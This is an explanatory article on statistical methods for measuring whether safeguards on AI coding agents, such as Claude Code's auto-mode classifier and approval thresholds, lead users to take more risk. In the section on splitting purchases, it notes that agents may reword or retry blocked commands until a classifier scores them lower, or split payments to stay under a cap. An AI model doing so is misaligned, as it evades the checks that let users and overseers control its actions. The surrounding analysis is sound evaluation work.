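Removing the classifier's cost may have led people to run the agent more, regardless of how safe they thought it was. Users who were already in auto mode before August offer a way to check, because the new default didn't affect them but the price change did, and they could read the same announcement. If requests from these users on Team plans became riskier than those from similar users on Enterprise plans, the price or the publicity would be a more likely cause than the default.

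The September wave lacks a good comparison group, so it can't be used to repeat the test. By then, Team customers had been in auto mode for six weeks, and if their response was still growing, using them as the comparison group would bias the ordinary regression. The cloud customers who switched on 25 September did so only three days before Enterprise customers. After 28 September, the only people whose default Anthropic hadn't changed were those on old versions of the software, who may be unusual in other ways.

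A small random held-out group would have solved most of these problems. When the August change took effect, Claude Code already used feature flags, or remotely controlled switches, to set each session's starting mode, so Anthropic could probably have delayed the new default for a random few percent of Team accounts. It had another opportunity in late October, when it planned to make auto mode the default in most of its other apps, again starting with individual and Team plans.

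## When every user gets the safeguard at once

Difference-in-differences requires some users who don't have the safeguard. If a company gives it to everyone on the same day, the analyst has to predict how users would have behaved without it. The analyst can base this prediction on users' earlier behaviour, or on people and products that the launch didn't reach.

Britain's seat belt law had the same problem, because belts became compulsory on 31 January 1983 for everyone in the front seats of cars and light vans. *Road Casualties in Great Britain During the First Year with Seat-Belt Legislation* used monthly figures from January 1979, allowed for trends, seasons and traffic, and found clear falls in casualties among drivers and front-seat passengers. Risk compensation should appear in casualties among other road users, but *The Effects of Mandatory Seatbelt Use in Great Britain* found that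 changes in those casualties were in line with normal seasonal and annual fluctuations, at least on the data then available.

### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series is a series of regular measurements from before and after a launch. The analyst fits a line to the earlier measurements, extends it past the launch, and measures how far the later ones depart from it. Ignoring the earlier trend can lead to false conclusions. *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?* describes studies that credited hospital safety programmes with a fall in deaths that had other explanations, including a decline that began before the programmes did.

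The standard model is a segmented regression, which Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain step by step:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 (T - T_0) X_t + \varepsilon_t$$

For an agent, $Y_t$ could be the percentage of delegated tasks in week *t* that include an irreversible action. *T* is the number of weeks since the data began, $T_0$ is the launch week, and $X_t$ is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. $\varepsilon_t$ is the remaining variation. The coefficients are:

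- $\beta_0$, the level at the start of the data
- $\beta_1$, the change per week before the launch
- $\beta_2$, the jump at the launch
- $\beta_3$, the change in the weekly slope after the launch

Suppose the share starts at 5 percent and rises by 0.05 percentage points a week until a launch in week 20. It then jumps by 0.3 points and starts rising by 0.1 points a week (all invented numbers). By week 30, the old trend would have reached 6.5 percent, but the actual share is 7.3 percent. If the launch didn't change the number of tasks, *k* is 7.3/6.5, or about 1.12.

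The last term has to count time from the launch. The tutorial originally printed it as $\beta_3 T X_t$, which Lopez Bernal and colleagues replaced in a 2020 corrigendum. With the original version, the same data would give a $\beta_2$ of −0.7. An analyst who read that as the jump would report that risk fell on launch day, when it rose.

### Cycles, correlated weeks and the window

People probably delegate different work at weekends, so a daily series needs a separate term for each day of the week. Weekly totals avoid the problem. Yearly cycles are harder to handle. Many companies freeze risky software changes in December, so if a safeguard launches early that month and the data contain only one December, the regression can't separate the safeguard's effect from that of the freeze.

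Neighbouring weeks also tend to resemble each other, because one large project can raise risk for a month. Treating each week as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. If each week's departure from the trend has a correlation of 0.7 with the previous week's, 100 weeks contain about as much information about an average as 18 independent weeks. *Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures*, a study of chickenpox in a Chinese city, found such correlation with the Breusch–Godfrey test and used Newey–West standard errors, which allow for it.

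A longer history gives a more precise estimate of the trend, but only if the trend was stable. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that old data can misrepresent the current trend. Last year's agent users may have been a smaller and more expert group working with a weaker model. An analyst could specify several windows in advance, such as 12, 26 and 52 weeks before launch, and report results for all of them.

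*Reported clinical breast examination activity in Bangladesh, 2019–2025* includes two other useful checks, repeating the analysis with a later interruption date and again with only the 48 facilities that reported consistently. For an agent, the equivalent of those facilities would be users who were active throughout. The study also notes that a straight line can predict impossible values below zero. For a rare outcome such as irreversible actions, a model for counts or proportions avoids this.

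### The pattern that each explanation predicts

Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing the expected shape of an effect before looking at the results, because picking whichever shape fits best makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect. Their worked example is Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places. Earlier evidence suggested that the immediate heart risks of smoke disappear quickly, so they modeled only a sudden change and estimated an 11 percent fall in hospital admissions for acute coronary events.

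With a safeguard, different causes should produce different shapes:

| Cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Mechanical change that reaches everyone on one day | A jump at launch, then no further change |
| Mechanical change that reaches users gradually | A change that follows the share of sessions with the safeguard |
| Users learning to rely on the safeguard | Little change at launch, then a rise over several weeks |
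| Users responding to the announcement | A jump at the announcement, which may come before the launch |
| Users testing the safeguard | A brief rise that fades |

An analyst can easily mistake gradual uptake for learned reliance. If users install an update over six weeks, a mechanical fall in permission prompts will also take six weeks. To check for this, the analyst can replace the 0 or 1 in $X_t$ with the share of sessions that have the safeguard. If the safeguard halves the number of prompts, covering 40 percent of otherwise similar sessions should lower the total by 20 percent. Gradual uptake can't explain a change that continues after everyone has updated.

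A gradual rise after the launch may not be risk compensation. The company might have loosened its classifier a little each week or released a new model that month, or users might have come to trust the agent itself. A sudden jump isn't always a mechanical effect of the launch, because someone who reads about a new sandbox may hand over a riskier task that afternoon. The timing makes some explanations less likely, but the analyst still needs to know what would have happened without the launch.

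### Synthetic control

Comparison series that didn't get the safeguard can help, but often no single series resembles the exposed group closely enough. Synthetic control, which Abadie (2020) reviews in *Using Synthetic Controls*, combines several of them into a weighted average:

$$\hat{Y}_t = \sum_j w_j Y_{jt}, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

$Y_{jt}$ is the value of comparison series *j* at time *t*, and $w_j$ is its weight. The analyst chooses weights so that the weighted blend of these series matches the exposed group before the launch. The estimated effect is the gap between the exposed group and the blend after the launch.

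Abadie's main example is the effect of German reunification in 1990 on income per head in West Germany. Even before 1990, a simple average of 16 other rich countries didn't match West Germany's income. A weighted average of 42 percent Austria, 22 percent United States, 16 percent Japan, 11 percent Switzerland and 9 percent Netherlands matched it closely for the 30 years before reunification.

Suppose that before launch, 6 percent of the exposed group's agent tasks were irreversible, compared with 4 percent in one comparison product and 8 percent in another. An equal blend of the two products matches the 6 percent. If they later reach 4.2 and 8.6 percent, the blend predicts 6.4 percent for the exposed group, and an actual figure of 7 percent would suggest an effect of 0.6 percentage points. If the exposed group had started at 9 percent, no blend could have matched it, because the weights can't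 be negative or add up to more than one. A real analysis would also have to match many weeks, not just one.

A close match over a long period is good evidence that the blend responds to the same influences as the exposed group, but a match over a few weeks may be luck, especially if there were many series to choose from. Abadie also points out that the weights don't depend on anything that happens after launch. A company could publish them beforehand so nobody can later pick the blend that gives the most convenient answer.

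To judge whether a gap is unusually large, the analyst can repeat the calculation for each comparison series as if it had received the safeguard. With ten comparison series, even if the real gap is the largest of the 11, the p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. This is above the usual 0.05 threshold, however large the effect is.

### CausalImpact

Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, developed a related method at Google and released it as a software package called CausalImpact. It models the exposed series as the sum of a changing trend, seasonal cycles if needed, and a regression on the comparison series. It fits this model to data from before the launch, then simulates many ways the series could have continued without the safeguard. Subtracting the simulations from the observed series gives a range of plausible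 effects for each day. Harvey and Durbin (1986), in *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties*, used the same family of models earlier to estimate the British law's effect on different categories of road user.

CausalImpact's weights can be negative, so it can use a comparison series that moves in the opposite direction from the exposed one. Negative weights also let it extrapolate beyond the comparison data, which Abadie's restrictions prevent.

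Brodersen and colleagues tested the method on an advertising campaign that ran in a randomly chosen half of 190 US market areas. The randomised experiment gave an estimated 84,700 extra clicks. CausalImpact estimated 88,400 when they used the areas without adverts as comparison series, and 85,900 when they used only web searches related to the advertiser's industry. They also looked for an effect in the areas without adverts and found a statistically insignificant 2 percent.

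This result is encouraging, but it comes from one campaign with a large effect of about 22 percent. In Brodersen and colleagues' simulations, the method missed a 1 percent effect about nine times in ten, even with six months of data after the launch. Its estimates also become less certain as time passes after the launch, which is a problem for studying learned reliance because it may take months to grow.

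A simpler option is to subtract a comparison series from the exposed one and fit an interrupted time series to the difference. In *Are We in Control?*, Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026) simulated several ways of using a comparison series, and this one had the least bias overall when they added splines, which are flexible curves that allow the gap between the series to drift. However, the simulated effects were all sudden jumps. Learned reliance is a slow drift, so a spline could absorb the response the analyst is looking for.

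### Comparison series for an agent

Some people will still use an old version of the agent without the safeguard. They may be unusual, for example because their employer is slow to approve updates, and the group changes every week as more of them update. As with the Enterprise customers in August, if they respond to the announcement, their response would hide part of the effect.

Another product from the same company may run on the same model, so its telemetry should reflect both holidays and improvements in the model. But users might move their riskiest tasks from that product to the newly protected agent. Each move raises risk in the agent's series and lowers it in the other product's, so the comparison exaggerates the increase. The other product may also get a safeguard, and the analyst then has to stop using it as a comparison.

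The analyst could instead compare tasks that the safeguard covers with tasks that it doesn't. After checkpoints launch, for example, they cover file edits but not emails. This comparison keeps the users the same, but a user who becomes generally careless will take more risk with both kinds of task. A rise in mistaken emails counts as evidence of risk compensation in the unprotected-outcome test, but using emails as the baseline would subtract that rise. The analyst therefore has to decide in advance whether to use emails as the test outcome or as the baseline.

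Abadie recommends leaving out series that the launch may have affected, or at least working out which way they would bias the result. It also helps to drop each comparison series in turn. If the estimate depends heavily on one product, the analyst should find out what else happened to that product.

### Microsoft's study of coding agents

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, used CausalImpact to study their colleagues at Microsoft. They followed engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub's similar agent, Copilot CLI, in the week of 5 January 2026, around when use inside the company began to grow rapidly. They measured the number of pull requests merged per engineer per day.

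For comparison, Murphy-Hill and colleagues randomly divided a sample of engineers who had never used either tool into ten groups and calculated a daily average for each. They fitted the model to data from the 461 days before the rollout and compared its predictions with data from the 115 days after. Adopters merged 24.0 percent more pull requests than predicted, with a 95 percent interval from 14.5 to 33.7 percent.

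They also ran the analysis with a placebo date, as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025. If the model were poor at predicting adopters' output, or if adopters had already been pulling ahead that autumn, this test should have shown an effect where there was none. The estimated change was −1.1 percent, with an interval from −10.6 to 8.6 percent. A persistent bias large enough to explain the whole 24 percent is therefore unlikely, though a bias of several percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

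A placebo test using an October date can't detect a change that began in January. The engineers chose whether and when to adopt an agent, and some may have done so because they were starting a busy project. The project alone would then have raised their output just as they adopted the agent. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't remove shocks specific to adopters.

Because the grouping is random, all ten series should behave alike apart from noise, so no blend of them is likely to resemble adopters much better than their overall average does. Grouping by product area or programming language would have given the model real differences to use.

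The study measured output, not risk, and adopting an agent is different from gaining a safeguard, so the 24 percent figure can't be used to estimate the size of an offset.

### Applying the design to irreversible actions

To look for risk compensation, an analyst could measure the weekly share of requests that would lead to an irreversible action instead of merged pull requests, with the same model labelling requests throughout. As with auto mode, the pre-launch data should end before any announcement.

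One placebo date is a weak test, and running the analysis for many earlier dates takes little extra work. If 40 of them give estimates between −0.5 and 0.5 points, an estimate of 0.4 points at the real launch would be unremarkable. The spread of these estimates also shows, before the launch, how large a response would have to be for the study to detect it. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so 40 dates provide much less evidence than 40 independent tests would.

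**Placebo outcomes** are measures that the safeguard shouldn't affect but other causes might. For a checkpoint feature, one could be the mix of programming languages in users' projects. A sudden shift in that mix at launch would suggest that the users or their work had changed. The launch may also have changed the records. For example, an update that adds a safeguard may also start logging more detail about each request, which could lead the labelling model to identify more requests as risky. *Effectiveness of brief interventions*, a review of treatments for drug use, reprints a Cochrane checklist for interrupted time series that includes a check on whether the intervention was unlikely to affect data collection.

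If the company later withdraws the safeguard and tells users, people who took more risk because they felt protected should become more careful again. A rise in risk-taking at launch followed by a fall at withdrawal is much stronger evidence than the rise alone, because any other cause would have to start and stop at the same times. If risk-taking doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret, because habits may persist for months and permission grants stay in place until someone deletes them.

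The reason for the withdrawal also matters. If the company removes a safeguard because it failed badly, news of the failure could itself make users more careful. Some users may switch to a product that still has the protection and take their riskiest tasks with them. Murphy-Hill and colleagues avoided a similar problem by ending their data on 29 April, shortly before Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose Claude Code and should move to Copilot CLI. For a removal test, the analyst would need to follow the same people across both products. It is better to study withdrawals that happen for other reasons than to arrange one, because withdrawing a working safeguard exposes users to harm.

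## Comparing actions just above and just below a threshold

A safeguard that reaches every user on the same day may still apply to only some actions. For example, an agent may ask for confirmation only for actions with a risk score above some limit, or for purchases of 100 dollars or more. Purchases of 99 and 101 dollars are probably similar, as are the people making them, but only the 101-dollar purchase triggers a prompt. With regression discontinuity, analysts compare cases just above and just below such a cut-off and attribute a jump in outcomes to the rule that takes effect there.

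No published study appears to have used this method on agent logs. Agarwal and colleagues used staggered adoption dates, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues used CausalImpact. The closest precedent is a study of Facebook comments.

### The gap at the cut-off

*A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2019) explains the method with Turkey's 1994 mayoral elections. In municipalities that elected a mayor from an Islamic party, a smaller share of young women, on average, went on to finish high school. But that share was generally lower wherever these parties had more support, whoever won. Where the party only just won, the share was about 3 percentage points higher than where it only just lost, although the 95 percent interval (−0.3 to 6.3) includes zero.

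The quantity to estimate is the gap between two limits:

$$\tau = \lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid X = x] \; - \; \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid X = x]$$

*X* is the score or price, *c* is the cut-off, and *Y* is the outcome. The gap in average *Y* at *c* equals the average effect of the rule on cases at the cut-off if average outcomes, both with and without the prompt, would change smoothly as *X* passes *c*. The effect may differ for cases far from the cut-off.

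Few cases lie exactly at the cut-off, so the analyst extends a line to it from each side:

1. Choose a bandwidth *h* and keep only cases within that distance of the cut-off.
2. Give nearer cases more weight, usually 1 − |*X* − *c*|/*h*.
3. Fit one straight line to the cases below the cut-off and another to those above.
4. Subtract the height of the first line at the cut-off from the height of the second.

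A wider bandwidth includes more data and so gives a less noisy estimate, but a straight line may fit badly over the longer range. Standard software picks the bandwidth expected to give the smallest overall error. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) notes that automatic selection also makes it harder to search for a bandwidth that gives a preferred result. According to *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019), the bandwidth chosen this way is proportional to the sample size to the power −1/5, so halving it takes 32 times as much data.

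The analyst should also plot the average outcome in narrow bins of the score, with the fitted lines on top, because a plot of every raw case usually hides the jump.

### A 100-dollar spending cap

Suppose an agent buys office supplies and needs the user's approval for any purchase of 100 dollars or more. The outcome is whether the user's next task includes an irreversible action. All the figures are invented.

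| Price | Approval needed | Next task includes an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| $80 to $90 | No | 10.5% |
| $90 to $100 | No | 11.5% |
| $100 to $110 | Yes | 14.5% |
| $110 to $120 | Yes | 15.5% |

With equal numbers of purchases in each row, the average risk is 11 percent for purchases below the cap and 15 percent for those above it, a difference of 4 points. But risk also rises with price on both sides, by 1 point for every 10 dollars. At the 100-dollar cap, the line for the cheaper purchases reaches 12 percent and the line for the more expensive ones starts at 14 percent, so the jump is only 2 points.

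Some users may have a rule that lets the agent spend more without asking. If that applies to a fifth of purchases near the cap, crossing it raises the chance of a prompt from 0 to 80 percent. The analyst then divides one jump by the other:

$$\text{effect of a prompt} = \frac{\text{jump in the outcome}}{\text{jump in the chance of a prompt}} = \frac{2}{0.8} = 2.5 \text{ points}$$

This version, called a fuzzy design, estimates the effect for purchases where crossing the cap determines whether a prompt appears. It assumes that crossing the cap affects the next task only through the prompt.

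Regression discontinuity needs about four times as much data as a randomised experiment, because estimating the height of a line at its end takes more data than estimating an average. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 12 to 14 percent, an experiment would need about 4,400 purchases in each group. Regression discontinuity would need nearly 18,000 on each side of the threshold, all within the bandwidth.

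### Confirmation above a risk score

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products, including Cursor, estimate an action's risk and ask the user only when the estimate passes a threshold. This is the most promising of the agent cases for this comparison, because users can't see the risk score and so would find it harder to aim for than a price.

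Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a working system with such cut-offs. It ranks code changes by their predicted chance of causing an incident. By default, a change written by a person qualifies for automatic review only if it is among the safest 5 percent. The limit for changes written by AI tools is typically the safest 20 percent, or 50 percent if the tool has a good record.

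An analyst could compare engineers whose changes fell just inside the safest 5 percent with those whose changes fell just outside it. The first group can release their code before any human review, while the second must wait for a colleague to review it. If automatic review makes people less careful, the first group's next changes should be riskier than the second's. The design would be fuzzy because changes inside the cutoff must also pass other checks, including a review by a language model.

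Adams and colleagues instead reported results after Meta relaxed a cut-off from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent. Engineers later reversed automatically reviewed changes a third as often as other changes. Because the system selects low-risk changes for automatic review, that ratio can't show whether relaxing the cut-off was safe, and Adams and colleagues don't present it as a causal estimate.

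Some scores are too coarse for this method. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that scores agents' plans and admits those that reach 0.80. The 979 admitted plans had only four different scores: 0.81, 0.855, 0.99 and 1. With so few values, a line fitted near the cut-off would depend almost entirely on the assumption that the trend is straight.

### Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session

Claude Code's auto mode returns the user to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Approving the next action turns auto mode back on. According to Anthropic's documentation, any allowed action resets the consecutive count, while the session count keeps rising until it reaches twenty.

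The step from two blocks to three is another possible cut-off, but a weak one, because there are no values in between that would let the analyst compare sessions ever closer to the line. The sessions also differ in what the agent did after the second block. In sessions with two blocks, the agent found an action the classifier would allow, while in sessions with three, it tried something else that the classifier blocked. Users in the sessions with three blocks may have made vaguer requests or given the agent riskier jobs.

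Random false positives can't explain many of these sessions. At the 0.4 percent false-positive rate from Anthropic's tests, and with independent errors, twenty blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average, and the chance that any given three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked is about 1 in 16 million. A more likely cause, given in Anthropic's documentation, is that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

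The difference between 19 and 20 blocks is proportionally smaller, but few sessions reach that many, and some frustrated users will have given up or changed mode first. Many will also have already seen a prompt after three blocks in a row.

The classifier might provide a better score. Its first stage gives a one-token verdict, and a language model assigns a probability to that token. If Anthropic recorded the probability, an analyst could compare actions that the first stage only just flagged with those it only just let through. Since the second stage clears most false alarms, the share of actions blocked might rise only slightly at the threshold. The comparison would also measure the effect of blocking an action rather than the effect of returning to manual approval.

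### Splitting purchases and rewording actions

All these comparisons fail if users can choose which side of the threshold they fall on. A user who wants a $104 chair without the approval step might pick a cheaper one or pay in two parts. If hurried users do this and careful ones don't, the purchases left just above the cap come from unusually careful users. Their next tasks would be safer even if the prompt had no effect.

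Agents can do the same without being told to. After a block, an agent may reword a command until it gets a lower risk score. If the scoring model produces slightly different scores each time, retrying the same command may be enough. In recent versions of Claude Code, the agent usually receives only the words "Blocked by classifier", which give it less information for rewording the command than a full explanation would.

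The economist Justin McCrary proposed a test for this in 2008. It estimates the density of cases on each side of the cut-off and checks for a jump. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) ranks it as the most important check on the design. A simpler version counts the cases on each side of the cut-off within a narrow window. Within 2 percentage points of a tie in the Turkish elections, the Islamic party won 53 municipalities and lost 47, a split that could easily arise by chance.

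Bunching estimates, which economists developed largely to study taxes, measure the size of the response. The analyst fits a smooth curve to the counts well away from the cut-off and uses it to predict the counts nearby. These numbers are invented:

| Price | Predicted purchases | Actual purchases |
|---|---|---|
| $90 to $100 | 600 | 780 |
| $100 to $110 | 550 | 370 |

There are 180 more purchases than expected below the cap and 180 fewer above it. About a third of the purchases expected between 100 and 110 dollars seem to have moved below the cap.

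Many shops price items at 99.99 dollars, so some payments would cluster just below 100 dollars even without a cap. The analyst can compare the pattern with the months before the cap, or with teams whose cap is 150 dollars. Unlike choosing a cheaper item, splitting a 104-dollar purchase into two payments of 52 dollars reduces the number of payments just above the cap without adding any just below it, so the analyst should also look for pairs of payments to the same seller within a few hours.

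Crowding invalidates the standard comparison, but it is also evidence of how people respond to the rule. A user who splits a payment to avoid a delay may not feel any safer, so splitting isn't necessarily risk compensation. It still counts towards the offset fraction if it lets through harm that the cap would otherwise have prevented. If the agent splits payments on its own initiative, the resulting loss doesn't come from a change in user behaviour.

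A donut-hole check, which leaves out the cases closest to the threshold, helps when people make only small adjustments, but it can't deal with someone who splits a 190-dollar order. A better remedy is to use the score from before anyone could change it. Cattaneo and colleagues give the example of a scholarship that depends on an exam grade, where some parents appeal when their child narrowly misses out. The appeals make the final grades unreliable for this comparison, but the original grades can still be used. For an agent, the equivalent is the price of the whole order as first requested, or the risk score of the first attempt. The design then becomes fuzzy, because some orders will have crossed the threshold by the time the rule applies.

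### The effect of one prompt

Even a perfect comparison at the 100-dollar cap estimates only the effect of one prompt. Someone buying a 99-dollar chair has the same cap as someone buying a 101-dollar chair, and may know just as much about it. If the cap makes everyone less careful, risk rises equally on both sides, so the added risk could cancel the safeguard's entire benefit without producing a jump at 100 dollars.

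Knowing about a rule can affect an agent's behavior separately from running into it. In *agent-risk* (2026), announcing a gate in the prompt made the agent abort more often than predicted from logs of runs on the same tasks without the announcement.

Outcomes after the prompt are closer to risk compensation. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used this approach on Facebook, where a classifier scores comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hides a comment that scores above one cut-off, and deletes it and warns the user if it scores above a higher one. The researchers took each user's first comment near a cut-off and followed the user for up to 28 days.

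Among users with no recent violation, deletion led to 0.12 fewer hidden or deleted comments over the next week, about half the average of 0.23 for users just below the cut-off. Users whose comments were deleted also posted less at first. That effect faded, but the fall in rule-breaking lasted through the 28 days. Hiding a comment had no clear effect. The study shows that a single automatic decision can change what people do later, in this case by making them more careful.

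For an agent, the outcome could be how risky the user's next task is. A riskier task after a prompt may mean the prompt reassured the user that the product catches dangerous actions, while a safer one may mean it reminded them of the danger. The user's next permission grant is harder to interpret, because people may write a broad rule just to stop further prompts. Some prompts also include buttons for "don't ask again" or for switching to auto mode, which users without a prompt never see. The analyst should exclude choices made through those buttons and count only later ones.

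The approval rate can't be the outcome, because users aren't asked to approve actions below the cut-off. A similar problem arose in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a randomised study of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When prompted about such actions, people who had written their own permission rules approved 66.8 percent, compared with 40.3 percent for a group without such rules. But the first group saw prompts only for actions that their rules had left open, so the study doesn't treat the difference as an effect of writing rules.

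### Noisy scores, moving cut-offs and bundled consequences

Random noise in a risk score doesn't necessarily bias the comparison. If two equally risky actions score 69 and 71 and the limit is 70, chance determines which one triggers a prompt, much as in an experiment. Labelling error does affect how to interpret the result, since actions scored near 70 may not be especially risky. The comparison requires the exact score that the product used at the time, because rescoring old actions with a newer model puts some of them on the wrong side of the limit and makes the jump there harder to detect.

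The log should also record the cut-off in force for each action, so that the analyst can measure distance from the right one. When a company moves a cut-off, as Meta did, the jump should move with it. If the jump stays at the old cut-off, that suggests another cause, unless habits formed under the old rule have persisted. The size of the effect may also change. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who gets five requests a day will read them more carefully than one who gets five hundred, so a prompt may have less effect once a lower cut-off has made prompts common.

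The same threshold can mean different things at different times. Before version 2.1.203 of Claude Code, the classifier blocked any direct push to a project's default branch, but it now allows most of them, so three blocks in a row indicate something different in newer sessions. What happens at the limit has also changed for automated runs with nobody available to answer a prompt. In March, Anthropic described Claude Code ending such a run, but by September its documentation described the agent continuing without the blocked action.

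Finally, one cut-off may trigger several actions. On Facebook, a user with a recent violation had the comment deleted and also could not post for a day. At the higher cut-off, the comparison was between deleting a comment and hiding it, rather than doing nothing. A spending cap might prompt the user, alert a manager and hold the payment, so the jump would measure the combined effect of all three. To isolate the effect of the prompt, the company could set the manager's alert at 150 dollars and leave only the prompt at 100.

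## Users who choose the safeguard for themselves

A cut-off is useful because users can't easily choose which side of it an action falls on. But many agent safeguards are optional settings, and the people who turn one on may differ from those who leave it off. Comparing the two groups then mixes the effect of the safeguard with the effects of whatever led people to choose it.

### Selection in both directions

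People may adopt a safeguard because they are already cautious. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State in the 1990s, when buyers could still choose whether to have airbags. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get them, so a simple comparison would attribute the effects of the drivers' caution to the airbags. After modelling the choice of car together with the risk of an accident, Winston and colleagues found no significant effect of airbags or antilock brakes on accidents, and concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. This is weak evidence of a full offset, because only 32 accidents in the sample involved even a possible injury.

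Selection can also make riskier users more likely to have the safeguard. Injury claims rose after car models got airbags, which looks like risk compensation. Harless and Hoffer (2003), in *Testing for offsetting behavior and adverse recruitment among drivers of airbag-equipped vehicles*, considered whether dangerous drivers were more likely to be in those cars. The share of new cars in daily rental service more than doubled while airbags were spreading, and rental drivers behave much worse than other drivers. The rise in claims may therefore be partly due to a change in who was driving.

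A person using agents can choose differently for each task. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all the code he writes but goes back to approving actions himself when the work touches other teams, so his manual sessions are the more sensitive ones. Someone else might do the opposite, since Anthropic launched auto mode partly for people who want to start a large task and walk away.

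In the invented table below, 1,000 cautious users include an irreversible action in 2 percent of their tasks, and 1,000 bold users include one in 8 percent of theirs. Everyone delegates the same number of tasks, and the safeguard changes nobody's behaviour. In each row, 60 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other turn the safeguard on.

| Who adopts more | Irreversible share with the safeguard | Irreversible share without it | Apparent effect | True effect |
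|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious users | 3.5% | 6.0% | −2.5 points | 0 |
| Bold users | 6.5% | 4.0% | +2.5 points | 0 |

An analyst would conclude from the first row that the safeguard makes people careful, and from the second that it makes them reckless.

### More pull requests in auto mode

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25 percent more pull requests. Anthropic didn't specify in the announcement whether it compared them with other users or with their own earlier output.

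If the comparison is with other users, much of the gap could have existed before anyone adopted the safeguard. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output with AI. Before the early adopters began using Cursor or Claude Code, they were already producing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues. Measured against each developer's own earlier output, the rise at adoption was about 12 percent.

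Anthropic's figure shows that auto mode is associated with higher output on these plans, which makes sense if agents spend less time waiting for approval. It can't measure an offset, because a count of pull requests doesn't record how risky the work was or how closely anyone checked it. Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, that would show only that people get more done with it.

### Severe harm in flagged sessions

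Anthropic's other comparison, of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, is closer to safety. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for severity and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. On the severity scale:

- 0 is a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file.
- 7 is damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.
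- 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

Harm at severity level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic didn't publish how often each mode's sessions get flagged. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain severe harm. The safety systems flag all 63 in each mode, but they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer and have more chances to trigger a flag. The shares would then be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though severe harm was equally common in both modes. If the systems flagged both modes equally often, the same shares would mean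 that severe harm was 62 percent less common in auto mode. If they flagged auto mode less often, the difference would be larger.

Estimates of seat belts' effects have had a similar problem. The US government expected that raising belt use to 90 percent would prevent 5,536 deaths a year, while Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. They attribute the difference to the government estimating belt use from drivers in fatal crashes instead of all drivers.

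The two modes may also have handled different work. An agent can delete production data only if it can reach a production system, and Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes production changes themselves. If people were already doing this in May and June, the manual sessions included more of the work where level 7 harm is possible. Auto mode was not yet open to everyone, so its users were early adopters. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis, so the sample may leave out companies with the most sensitive code.

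The result is still what one would expect if the classifier stops harmful actions. It doesn't measure an offset, because nobody knows how much harm the auto mode users would have caused in manual mode, or in auto mode with their old habits.

### Speeding tickets in Israel

A study of Israeli cars has the same difficulty on a national scale. In *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) matched 132,901 speeding tickets from 2018 with 2.6 million cars. The three systems they studied warn drivers when they drift out of their lane, follow too closely or come near a pedestrian. Models with one of these systems had roughly 11 to 14 percent more speeding tickets, after adjusting for the number of cars, the distance they travelled and the type of car.

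Vertlib and colleagues then added each model's parking tickets to the analysis, as a sign of how readily its drivers break rules. The difference disappeared for models without parking tickets and grew with the number of tickets. They interpret this as risk compensation among drivers prone to violations.

Selection could produce the same pattern, because people who like to drive fast may buy newer and more powerful cars, which are also more likely to have warning systems. The analysis controlled for broad categories such as SUVs and sports cars, but not for a car's age or horsepower. It also used totals for 6,318 car models, so it can't show that the drivers who parked illegally were the ones who sped. Data from a single year can't show whether anyone drove faster after getting a warning system.

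### Randomised invitations

The strongest remedy is to randomise which users are encouraged to turn on the safeguard, while still letting every user choose. *Adaptive Experimentation When You Can't Experiment* (2024) describes this approach, called an encouragement design, for online services whose users decide which features to use, and explains how to estimate a feature's effect from it. For an agent, the company could send a random half of users a message inviting them to turn on the safeguard. The analyst would then compare the two halves as assigned, whatever each user chose, as in a randomised rollout.

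Many users ignore invitations, which makes an effect harder to detect. If the message leads only 10 percent of users to turn on the safeguard, and each of them responds by 0.20 percentage points, the average across all invited users changes by just 0.02 points. Detecting that change takes about 100 times as many users as an experiment that could turn on the safeguard for everyone, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

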